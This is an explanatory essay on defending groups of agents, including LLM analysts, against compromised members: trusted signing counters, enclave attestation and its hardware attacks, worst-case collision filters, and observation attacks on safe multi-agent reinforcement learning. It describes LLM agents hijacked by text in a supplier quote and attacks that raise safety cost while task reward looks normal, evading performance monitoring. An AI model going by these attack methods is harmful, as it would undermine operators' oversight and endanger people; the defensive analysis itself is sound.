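If agents sign their messages and the network delivers them within a known time, a group of 2*f* + 1 agents can outvote *f* compromised members. Without the time limit, the group needs 3*f* + 1 agents. Giving each agent a small tamper-proof device lowers the number to 2*f* + 1, even if messages can arrive arbitrarily late.

The theory behind such devices is the hybrid fault model. Its central assumption, as *DuoBFT* (Arun and Ravindran, 2020) describes it, is that an attacker may control everything in an agent except one trusted component, which may crash but otherwise always follows its program. The attacker can cut the component's power or intercept its messages, but can't read its secrets or change what it does. The model therefore combines the two assumptions behind most defences, that at most *f* of *n* agents are compromised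 and that each agent contains a small part the attacker can't corrupt.

The component only has to stop its agent from telling different things to different agents, so it can be far too simple to work out the price of a monitor.

### Two prices from one liar

Suppose analysts A, B and C agree on prices without a manager. A proposes a price, and they accept any price that gets two of the three votes. They can't require all three votes, because one analyst may have crashed.

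An attacker who controls agent A has it send B a signed proposal of $300 and C a signed proposal of $940, each with A's vote for it. B and C each add their own vote, so B counts two votes for $300 and C counts two for $940. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same example to explain why equivocation is so damaging.

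The signatures would expose A as soon as B and C compared messages, but without a time limit, B and C may already have acted on different prices.

### A counter that signs messages

Each analyst now gets a device that holds a secret signing key and a counter. When the analyst submits a message, the device adds one to the counter and signs the message together with the new number, so it never uses a number twice. The analysts ignore messages without a device's signature and process each sender's messages in numerical order, without skipping any.

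A can still get both prices signed, but each price gets a different number, say 47 for $300 and 48 for $940. B receives message 47 and accepts it. C receives message 48, but the last message it processed from A was 46, so it requests 47.

If A supplies number 47, C learns about the $300 proposal and has signed proof that A contradicted itself. If A refuses, C processes nothing further from A. B and C do not accept conflicting proposals in either case.

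*Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this method, which detects equivocation, from one that prevents it. In the second method, the device labels each message with its place in the procedure, such as "order 52, first proposal", and signs only one message per label. C can then accept a proposal without first checking A's earlier messages, but the device has to contain some of the procedure's rules, so reviewers have more code to check.

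Neither kind of device can make A send anything. The analysts still need a way to replace a proposer that stays silent.

### Why *f* fewer agents are enough

The saving comes from the overlap between two groups of voters. Since *f* agents may never answer, an agent has to act once it has votes from *n* − *f* agents, a group called a quorum. Any two quorums share at least 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* members.

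- **Without the devices,** all *f* liars could be in the overlap and vote for a different price in each quorum. The overlap must therefore contain at least one honest agent as well, so *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, which gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.
- **With the devices,** even a liar can't get two conflicting votes accepted. One common member is enough, whether or not it is honest, so *n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, which gives *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

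| Liars | Agents without devices | Votes needed | Agents with devices | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **2** | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **3** | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The devices therefore reduce the number of agents needed by *f*. Alternatively, a company that keeps seven analysts can tolerate three liars instead of two. Bessani and colleagues point out that extra members are expensive partly because they have to fail independently, and the supply of different systems is limited. This is a problem for analysts built on language models, which tend to make the same mistakes.

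The saving applies only when the agents count the votes themselves and can't rely on a time limit. If a trusted program collects the analysts' prices and takes the median, 2*f* + 1 analysts are already enough.

### From logs to counters

According to Bessani and colleagues, the first protocol that needed only 2*f* + 1 members dates to 2004. It relied on a trusted component distributed across the machines. Later designs gave each machine its own trusted component, which became simpler over time.

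Attested append-only memory, introduced in 2007, is a trusted log. *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues, 2023) explains that an agent can add a message to a free slot in the log, but can never replace a message or go back to a slot it skipped. On request, the component that holds the log signs a statement of what a slot contains. The drawback is that this component has to store the messages.

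TrInc (2009) relied mainly on counters. Its component signs a message together with a new counter value, so it needs to store only the last few messages.

MinBFT, published in 2013, needs only one counter per member. The leader sends everyone a numbered proposal, each member sends everyone a numbered confirmation, and a member acts once it has *f* + 1 matching confirmations. PBFT, the standard protocol without trusted components, needs another round of messages so that members can compare what the leader told them. MinBFT skips that round because its leader can't get conflicting proposals accepted.

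### Where the saving disappears

Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012) proved that if messages can arrive arbitrarily late, agreement still requires more than 3*f* members even when every agent has a device that stops it from equivocating. Fewer members can be enough only if they can also prove to one another who sent a message.

Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither non-equivocation nor transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) illustrates the problem in a group of three members. Suppose A is honest and proposes a price of $300 to B and C, but its message to C is late. B is compromised and tells C that A proposed $940. C can't wait forever for A, and B's message is the same one an honest B would send if A had proposed $940. C therefore accepts the wrong price, even though B never equivocated.

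A signature that C can check for itself solves this, because B can't forge A's signature. Clement and colleagues showed that more than 2*f* members are enough when a system has both properties, and the signing counter provides both.

The saving also disappears if too few agents have the device. Gunn, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* that a group without a time limit needs either 3*f* + 1 members of any kind or 2*f* + 1 members with the device. The reason is again the overlap of *n* − 2*f* members. If that many members lack the device, they could fill the whole overlap, and the attacker can control them all when *n* is at most 3*f*.

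Suppose a company has six analysts and wants to tolerate two liars. Any two quorums of four share at least two members. If two analysts lack the device, they may be the liars and the entire overlap, so the procedure fails. If only one lacks it, every overlap includes an analyst with the device. The company therefore needs five devices, and buying four gains it no extra tolerance. (Fewer devices can still make agreement faster. Gunn and colleagues' own protocol has 3*f* + 1 members and uses only the current leader's counter.)

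In a group of three, an attacker who controls A and can make its device sign two messages with the number 47 can again give B and C different prices, just as if A had no device. Arun and Ravindran designed DuoBFT to limit this risk. It has 3*f* + 1 members and offers two levels of confirmation. The fast one takes *f* + 1 votes and relies on the devices, while the slower one takes 2*f* + 1 votes and doesn't. With four analysts, the company could accept two votes for a cheap keyboard and wait for three before buying a server. If someone broke the devices, only the fast confirmations would become unreliable.

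### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

Few companies will build a special chip to count messages, so most recent designs use a secure enclave. This is an area of memory that the processor protects from all other software on the computer, including the operating system. Intel's SGX is the best known. An attacker who takes over the operating system can still shut the enclave down or delay its messages, but isn't supposed to be able to read or alter its contents.

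Other agents need evidence that a message came from a genuine enclave. They get it through remote attestation, which Gao and Chang (2022), in *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment*, describe in three steps:

1. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the program when it loads the enclave.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key.
3. A distant user checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected program.

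This shows which program started, but not whether it has mistakes. An enclave can run almost any program, so its owner could put the whole agreement procedure inside. Gupta and colleagues object that this gives the protected code far more power than it needs. A counter is also much easier to verify than a whole agreement procedure.

Enclaves have a weakness that a purpose-built chip can avoid. They lose their memory when the power fails, so a program that needs to keep its state has to store an encrypted copy on the computer's ordinary disk. An attacker who controls the computer can't read or change the copy, but he can restart the enclave with an old one, which is called a rollback attack. If the old copy contains the counter value 46, the enclave will sign a second message with the number 47.

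### The dispute over 2*f* + 1

Gupta and colleagues argue that reducing the group to 2*f* + 1 members is a mistake, and they raise three objections. They would keep 3*f* + 1 members and use trusted components to make agreement faster. Bessani and colleagues replied to each objection. Several members of Bessani's group had designed the criticized protocols, so they knew the details well but also had an interest in defending their own work.

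The first objection is that a customer may never get a usable answer. Suppose a group has three members, and its leader is compromised. The leader sends an order only to member R, and their two votes are enough for R to carry it out. R reports the result to the customer, who needs two matching reports because any single one might be false. The leader sends no report, and the third member hasn't heard about the order because R's messages to it are late. The third member can't replace the leader with only its own vote, so the customer keeps waiting for a second report.

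Bessani and colleagues accept that this can happen, but point out that some protocols with 3*f* + 1 members have the same flaw. They propose that each member that reaches a decision forward it to the others with proof. They calculate that if members handle 500 requests at a time, this adds 2% more messages per request in a group that tolerates 10 faults, and 5% in one that tolerates 30. For requests of 256 bytes, they estimate that bandwidth use would rise by 10% in the smaller group and 89% in the larger, without an optimisation that would shrink the proofs. The flaw can therefore be repaired, though Gupta and colleagues were right that the repair can use much more bandwidth in a large group.

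The second objection is that an agent's counter may be rolled back. Gupta and colleagues show that a leader who can reset its counter can make honest members carry out different orders under the same number. Hardware counters that survive a restart would prevent this, but they take tens of milliseconds per use and wear out after a limited number of writes.

Bessani and colleagues answer that a protocol can keep the counter and signing key only in the enclave's memory. An attacker who restarts the enclave then gets an empty one, which the other members treat as crashed. This prevents the contradiction, but the service stops if more than *f* enclaves lose power at once. An administrator can save and restore the counter during planned maintenance, but then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

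Leinweber and Hartenstein (2025), in *Not eXactly Byzantine*, explain that to bring back a crashed member, the other members first have to agree on which messages it sent before the crash. If messages can be arbitrarily late, no member can be sure it has received them all. Their system, NxBFT, therefore relies on a time limit during recovery, although it needs none in normal operation.

The third objection concerns speed. A counter only goes up, so a member that has signed its vote on order 53 can't then sign one on order 52. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such protocols must handle orders one after another. In their tests with 97 members, their protocols processed up to 185% more requests than those with 2*f* + 1 members.

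Bessani and colleagues reply that a member can use several counters, such as one for each stage of the procedure, and that one existing component can sign over a million messages a second on four processor cores. They also calculate that a leader must send its proposals to 3*f* other members instead of 2*f*, which takes 50% more bandwidth. However, they didn't repeat the speed tests. Some later evidence from Leinweber and Hartenstein supports them, since NxBFT processed 178,000 requests a second with 40 members in a data centre. But NxBFT's customers accept a single member's reply, which makes its task easier.

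Bessani and colleagues also found a possible gap in the alternative protocols, which let a leader create new counters. A dishonest leader might create two, sign $300 as number 1 on the first and $940 as number 1 on the second, and send them to different members. It is unclear from the published description how members would know which counter to accept. The researchers don't claim that the protocols are unsafe, but the example shows how a carelessly designed protocol can easily fail even when its counters work correctly.

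On balance, the reply establishes that 2*f* + 1 members can be enough, while Gupta and colleagues' objections show how much a real system has to get right. Speed hardly matters to the purchasing company because a language model typically takes seconds to produce an answer, so the company could use a slow hardware counter that survives restarts.

### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory.

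| Attack | Equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| **Battering RAM** | A board costing about $50, for servers with DDR4 memory | The protection of data in Intel SGX enclaves, and attestation on AMD's equivalent |
| **WireTap** | A board costing under $1,000, for DDR4 memory | The secrecy of the key with which an SGX machine signs attestations |
| **TEE.fail** | A board costing under $1,000, for the newer DDR5 memory | The secrecy of attestation keys on recent Intel servers, and of signing keys that a program kept inside AMD's equivalent |

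These attacks require physical access to the server as well as control of its software. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their enclaves protect against.

An attacker who steals an attestation key can run the counter program on an ordinary computer, present it as a genuine enclave, and sign as many messages as he likes with the number 47. If the group admits any machine with a valid attestation, he may also be able to add fake members until they outnumber the honest ones. A fixed list of members and their devices' keys would keep out the fake members but would not stop him from reusing the number.

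The supplier in the purchasing example can't do any of this by putting hostile text on a web page. The threat comes from whoever has access to the machine, so it matters most when several organisations each run their own agents. Leinweber and Hartenstein assume that operators don't attack their own enclaves. They are considering closely regulated organisations, such as transport companies that share a ticketing system, whose customers would notice manipulation. The same assumption would be risky for agents from unknown third parties.

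### What LLM agents gain

A signing counter gives LLM agents provable identities, puts their messages in a fixed order, and makes a reliable log possible. If the company discovers that it paid $940 for a monitor, it can follow the numbered messages back to the agent that first reported the price, and a gap in the numbers will reveal any withheld message. The log covers only messages sent through the devices, so agents must ignore instructions that reach them in other ways, such as through a shared folder.

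The counter doesn't ensure that messages are true. A hijacked analyst can still send everyone the false figure of $940 as message 47, with a valid signature. Many attacks on groups of LLM agents also need no equivocation. Berdoz and colleagues' attackers sent every agent the same message, and Wang and colleagues' attackers wrote only to the manager, so trusted counters would have prevented none of the failures in those experiments.

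Putting the entire analyst, including its language model, in an enclave would not solve this either. The enclave protects the model from the computer's owner, but the model still has to read the supplier's quote. If a sentence in the quote hijacks the model, attestation will not detect it, because the right model is still running with the right instructions.

A better trade-off would be to leave the model outside the enclave and put the code that exchanges, trims and averages prices inside it. An attacker who controlled an analyst's model could still choose the price that analyst submits, but he couldn't send different prices to different colleagues or miscalculate the average. The company would have to verify more protected code than with a simple counter, and it would still need enough honest analysts to outweigh the false price.

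## Collision guards for vehicles and robots among hostile agents

Suppose the company also runs driverless trucks in its warehouse yard. Unlike the payment gateway, a guard on a truck can't prevent harm just by refusing requests. It can block a command to accelerate, but a truck travelling at 10 m/s will still cover 10 metres in the next second. The guard therefore has to act before the danger is close, and it often has to replace a command with another, such as braking.

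Engineers call this kind of guard a safety filter. A planner, either a neural network or ordinary code, proposes an action many times a second. The filter intervenes only if the action would lead to an unsafe state, so the vehicle can avoid a collision even if an attacker controls the planner.

### A rule for every action

Many filters rely on a control barrier function. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, define it as a function *h* of the system's state, such as its positions and speeds, that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In its simplest form, the filter permits an action only if

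d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*k* × *h*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes under that action and *k* is a positive constant. Far from danger, *h* is large and may fall quickly. As *h* approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall, and it never becomes negative. A system that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe, provided that every safe state has at least one permitted action. If there are several, the filter chooses the one closest to what the planner wanted.

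Garg and colleagues list finding a suitable *h* among the main challenges of the method. If *h* depended only on the distance to the nearest vehicle, the filter would brake too late, because braking changes the truck's speed first and the distance only later.

A truck at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 2 seconds, over 10 metres. If a hostile vehicle approaches at up to 5 m/s, it covers another 10 metres in that time, so the truck needs a gap of 20 metres. For a gap of *d* metres and a truck speed of *v*, the same reasoning gives

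*h* = *d* − *v*²/10 − *v*.

The second term is the truck's stopping distance, and the third is the distance the hostile vehicle can cover while the truck stops. At 10 m/s, if the hostile vehicle approaches at full speed, *h* changes at a rate of −15 − 3*a*, where *a* is the truck's acceleration. With *k* = 1, the rule gives these limits:

| Gap | *h* | What the filter permits at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
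| **50 m** | 30 | Accelerating at up to 5 m/s² |
| **35 m** | 15 | Holding speed or braking |
| **26 m** | 6 | Braking at 3 m/s² or more |
| **20 m** | 0 | Braking at the full 5 m/s² |

### Allowing for the worst a hostile agent can do

Early work on barrier functions for groups of robots assumed that every robot followed the rule. Usevitch and Panagou (2021), in *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints*, dropped that assumption by dividing the change in *h* into the part that honest agents cause and the part that hostile agents cause. (They treat negative values of *h* as safe, so the signs below are reversed.) The honest agents have to choose actions that satisfy

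honest agents' contributions + hostile agents' worst contributions ≥ −*k* × *h*.

A hostile agent's worst contribution is the lowest value it can produce within its physical limits. A guarantee based on that value also covers anything else the agent might do, so it holds even if the attacker has full Byzantine control of the agent's movements. In the yard, at a gap of 20 metres, the truck contributes +5 by braking fully and the hostile vehicle contributes −5 by driving at full speed. The sum is zero, so *h* stays at zero, and it rises if the hostile vehicle slows down.

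Usevitch and Panagou assume that the honest agents know which agents are hostile. A designer who can't assume this can treat every other vehicle as hostile. Usevitch and Panagou also note that *h* can cover the safety of honest agents alone, so the trucks don't have to stop two hostile vehicles from hitting each other.

The truck needs a larger gap because its computer updates its commands only at intervals. With ten updates a second, the vehicles may come 1.5 metres closer before the computer reacts, so the truck needs a gap of 21.5 metres. Usevitch (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derives a general margin for this delay. The margin grows in proportion to the interval between updates.

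The 2026 paper also replaces the single number *h* with a matrix, which can express more complicated requirements, such as that a certain number of conditions must hold. It contains proofs but no experiments, and its guarantee holds only if a permitted action exists in every state considered. It assumes that each hostile agent has one action that is worst for the whole matrix. That may not be true when the matrix combines several conditions, since driving left might threaten one truck and driving right another.

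### Why the attacker needs physical limits

The 20-metre gap ensures only that the truck has stopped before the vehicles meet. If the truck can't retreat, a hostile vehicle that keeps coming will hit it, and a larger gap would only delay the collision. With a gap of 200 metres, the vehicles would still be 180 metres apart when the truck stopped, and the attacker would cover that distance in 36 seconds.

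The truck can stay out of reach only if it has room to move and is at least as fast as its pursuer. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) makes similar assumptions in its filter for uncrewed boats. Each boat must know its neighbours' positions and top speeds and be able to match those speeds.

The guarantee fails if the limit is wrong. If the hostile vehicle could reach 8 m/s, it would cover 16 metres while the truck stopped, so the truck would need 26 metres. With only 20, the vehicles would collide after about 1.4 seconds, with the truck still moving at about 3 m/s.

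The speed limit must also be one that the attacker can't change. If a vehicle's motor can reach 8 m/s and only its software holds it to 5 m/s, an attacker who controls the software can remove the limit. The designer should therefore use 8 m/s in the calculation unless a separate, protected component enforces the lower speed.

A filter that treats every neighbour as hostile doesn't need to assume a limit on how many are compromised. The number of hostile vehicles still matters, because a truck may have an escape route from one, but three can block every exit.

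### What caution costs

Treating honest vehicles as hostile wastes space. If two trucks drive towards each other at 10 m/s and both brake, each needs 10 metres to stop, so a gap of 20 metres is enough. If each must allow for the other continuing at 10 m/s, the gap must be 30 metres.

Paine and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this caution by simulating boats that crossed a circle 64 metres wide at the same time and had to avoid one another. They compared their filter with software that follows the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. All the boats in a given test used the same method, and they ran 100,000 encounters with each method.

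| Method | Collisions | Near misses | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Navigation rules only** | 34 | 929 | 22% | 3.6% |
| **Filter only** | 0 | 174 | 24% | 25% |
| **Both** | 0 | 13 | 21% | 5.4% |

Boats using only the filter travelled much further, because the filter specifies how a boat can stay safe but not which boat should give way. The navigation rules settle many encounters early, so the filter has less to do. Using both was safer than using either alone and avoided most of the extra distance.

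Even with no collisions in 100,000 encounters, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 100,000. The simulation also included no attackers, although each boat's filter assumed worst-case behavior from the others. In trials on the water, three uncrewed boats shared the circle with a boat whose human driver deliberately broke the navigation rules at times and steered as straight as possible. The uncrewed boats avoided him, but he wasn't trying to hit them, so this test was easier than the worst case the filter is designed for.

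Paine and colleagues set the filter to keep the boats 15 metres apart. They counted an approach within 10 metres as a near miss and one within 3 metres as a collision. The near misses mean that the filter failed to keep the 15-metre distance in at least 174 encounters, but the boats still had enough room to avoid a collision.

### When no action is safe

If the truck comes round a corner at 10 m/s and finds the hostile vehicle 15 metres away, *h* is −5 and the rule requires braking at about 6.7 m/s², which the truck can't do. A filter can also leave no permitted action when a vehicle has several neighbours, because avoiding one may mean moving towards another.

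Paine and colleagues handle such cases with slack variables, which relax the rules that can't be met, but only as much as necessary. The boat then does its best to return to safety. For the truck, this means braking as hard as it can. If the hostile vehicle keeps coming at 5 m/s, they still collide, but the truck will have slowed to about 3.7 m/s.

Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025) use a different fallback in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*. Each agent first looks for an action that satisfies the safety condition whatever the others do. If even one agent finds such an action, the whole group satisfies the condition. An agent that finds none falls back on an action close to a policy already known to be safe.

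The fallback works only if every agent uses it. If no agent finds a worst-case action, a hostile agent can ignore the safe policy and break the guarantee. In a simulation of two agents attached by springs to a shared load, the search for a worst-case action mostly failed when one of them came close to its position limit. This limitation is serious because an attacker would want to push the group towards those states. The filter is better suited to honest agents that can't coordinate their actions.

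Its guarantee is also a probability, because the agents don't know exactly how the system will respond. After the first step, the chance of leaving the safe states in each step is at most e^(−βε), where β measures aversion to risk and ε is a safety margin. In the experiments, Lederer and colleagues set ε to zero, which makes this limit 100%, so the evidence that the filter worked there comes from the simulations of only a few agents. Lederer and colleagues say the method generally suits small groups, because every agent needs to know the whole system's state and the worst-case search quickly becomes harder as the group grows.

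### Trusting some neighbours more than others

A truck could be less cautious around vehicles that have behaved well. In *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022), each robot adjusts *k* separately for each neighbour. It trusts a neighbour more when that neighbour leaves a comfortable safety margin and appears to change course to avoid the robot. More trust raises *k*, which lets the robot approach the limit faster.

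At a gap of 26 metres, for example, the truck has to brake at 3 m/s² when *k* is 1 but can hold its speed when *k* is 2.5. It must still brake fully at 20 metres in both cases, because *k* doesn't affect where *h* reaches zero.

Parwana and colleagues simulated three robots heading for their goals while one hostile robot chased one of them and two others did not react to other robots. The three had no information about which robots were hostile. They failed to reach their goals with a fixed *k*, but with trust they arrived and stayed close to their planned paths. This single scenario shows that the method can help, but not how often.

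An attacker who knows how robots assign trust could behave well until the robots let the attacker come close. The filter still accounts for the worst motion it predicts from the attacker, but in the simulation it assumed that a robot's velocity would change by at most 10% in a twentieth of a second, a limit the researchers checked against the simulated robots' behaviour. A real attacker might be able to turn faster, so a designer should base the limit on what the hostile vehicle can physically do.

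The proof also assumes that a robot can apply unlimited force, but a real truck's braking force is limited. Parwana and colleagues acknowledge that a robot surrounded by adversaries, with no escape path, will eventually be unable to avoid a collision, so trust can't help in that case.

### Safety learned in training

Engineers can also try to make the planner itself safe. In reinforcement learning, software agents learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning adds a score that rises when the agents act unsafely. It trains them to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total of that score below a threshold.

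This method can teach agents to cooperate on complicated tasks for which nobody knows a good *h*. But a limit on the expected cost allows some unsafe moments, and nothing checks an action after the trained network chooses it. The difference resembles the one between a language model's trained refusals and the payment gateway.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tests what an attacker could do to agents trained in this way. The attacker makes small changes to what some agents observe, but doesn't directly control their actions or change the other agents' observations. The experimenters chose the compromised agents at random and gave the attacker a great deal of knowledge, including the state of the whole system and the agents' trained networks.

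The experiments covered four training methods and three simulated benchmarks, in which agents jointly moved a running robot, turned an object with a robot hand, or drove cars through an intersection. The table gives the average safety cost for the robot hand, which six agents controlled, under the version of the attack that directly targeted safety.

| Training method | No attack | One agent compromised | Two | Three |
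|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MACPO** | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| **MAPPO-Lag** | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| **WCMASAC** | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| **HASAC-Lag** | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

The agents continued to do their task well. With MAPPO-Lag and three compromised agents, the average reward was 626.6, compared with 618.7 without an attack. A company that monitored only task performance would probably miss the attack. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the system's predicted safety cost with its actual safety cost, though they didn't test this defence.

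Random changes to three agents' observations raised MACPO's safety cost to 128.8, almost as much as the deliberate attack did. Agents trained with MACPO may therefore also be at risk from ordinary sensor errors. Random changes caused no safety cost for MAPPO-Lag, so a system that tolerates faulty sensors can still be vulnerable to an attacker.

### How fast the harm grows

Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much an attack at a single step can raise the expected safety cost:

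2*m*² × ε × *L* × *c* × (*p* + γ/(1 − γ)).

In this formula, *m* is the number of compromised agents and ε is the largest permitted change to an observation. *L* measures how strongly an agent's behaviour responds to such a change, *c* limits one agent's influence on the safety cost, and *p* is the highest chance that the next state is unsafe. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future costs count. For an attack that continues throughout a task, the limit has another term that grows with *m*³ε².

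Because the first limit grows with the square of *m*, Zhu and colleagues suggest that compromising more agents could do more damage than making larger changes to their observations. But this is only an upper limit, and the actual harm may grow much more slowly. If the increase in cost followed the square of *m*, three compromised agents would cause nine times the increase that one does. In the table, they cause between 1.6 and 3.2 times as much, so the growth is roughly proportional to *m* or slower. The averages vary widely between runs, and the table stops at three agents, so it doesn't show how the harm would grow in a larger group.

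Larger changes to the observations didn't always do more harm either. With two or three compromised agents, the attack was most effective at an ε of about 0.06, and raising ε further didn't reliably increase the cost.

### Filters and false observations

A run-time filter would catch many of the unsafe actions that such an attack produces, provided that it has accurate information. If it uses the same altered observations as the planner, it may approve an unsafe action. If the size of the errors is limited, the filter can allow for them. Suppose the truck's measured speed may be wrong by 0.5 m/s and the measured gap by 0.5 metres. A truck measured at 10 m/s may be travelling at 10.5 m/s, so it may need about 22 metres instead of 20.

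If the attacker can report any position, no margin is large enough. The filter then needs sensors that the attacker can't reach, and its software needs the same protection, since the Triton attackers took over a plant's safety controllers directly. With those protections, a company can combine the two approaches by letting a trained network drive while a filter checks its actions. Paine and colleagues report that their filter has already been used this way on groups of boats with learned behaviour.

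### Do shared safety rules make agents predictable?

Zhu and colleagues claim that safety rules can help an attacker. Agents that trust one another to stay within shared limits behave more predictably, and when one acts dangerously, the others tend to compensate. An attacker who anticipates this can choose actions that still cause harm after the others respond.

The results give this idea some support. An attack that accounted for the honest agents' responses generally did more harm than earlier attacks that ignored them. With MAPPO-Lag and three compromised agents, the cost was about 15% higher than under the next best attack. However, the study doesn't show that learned safety rules made the agents less safe overall, because it didn't test similar agents trained without them. Agents with no safety rules might be harder to predict and still have more collisions.

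A worst-case filter also makes a truck predictable, but it still protects against collisions when the attacker knows the rule, because the calculation already allows for the most harmful move the attacker can make. However, an attacker who knows that the truck always keeps its distance can repeatedly drive a hostile vehicle towards it, and the truck may never reach the loading dock. The company needs a way to remove the hostile vehicle, such as a switch outside the attacker's control that cuts that vehicle's power.
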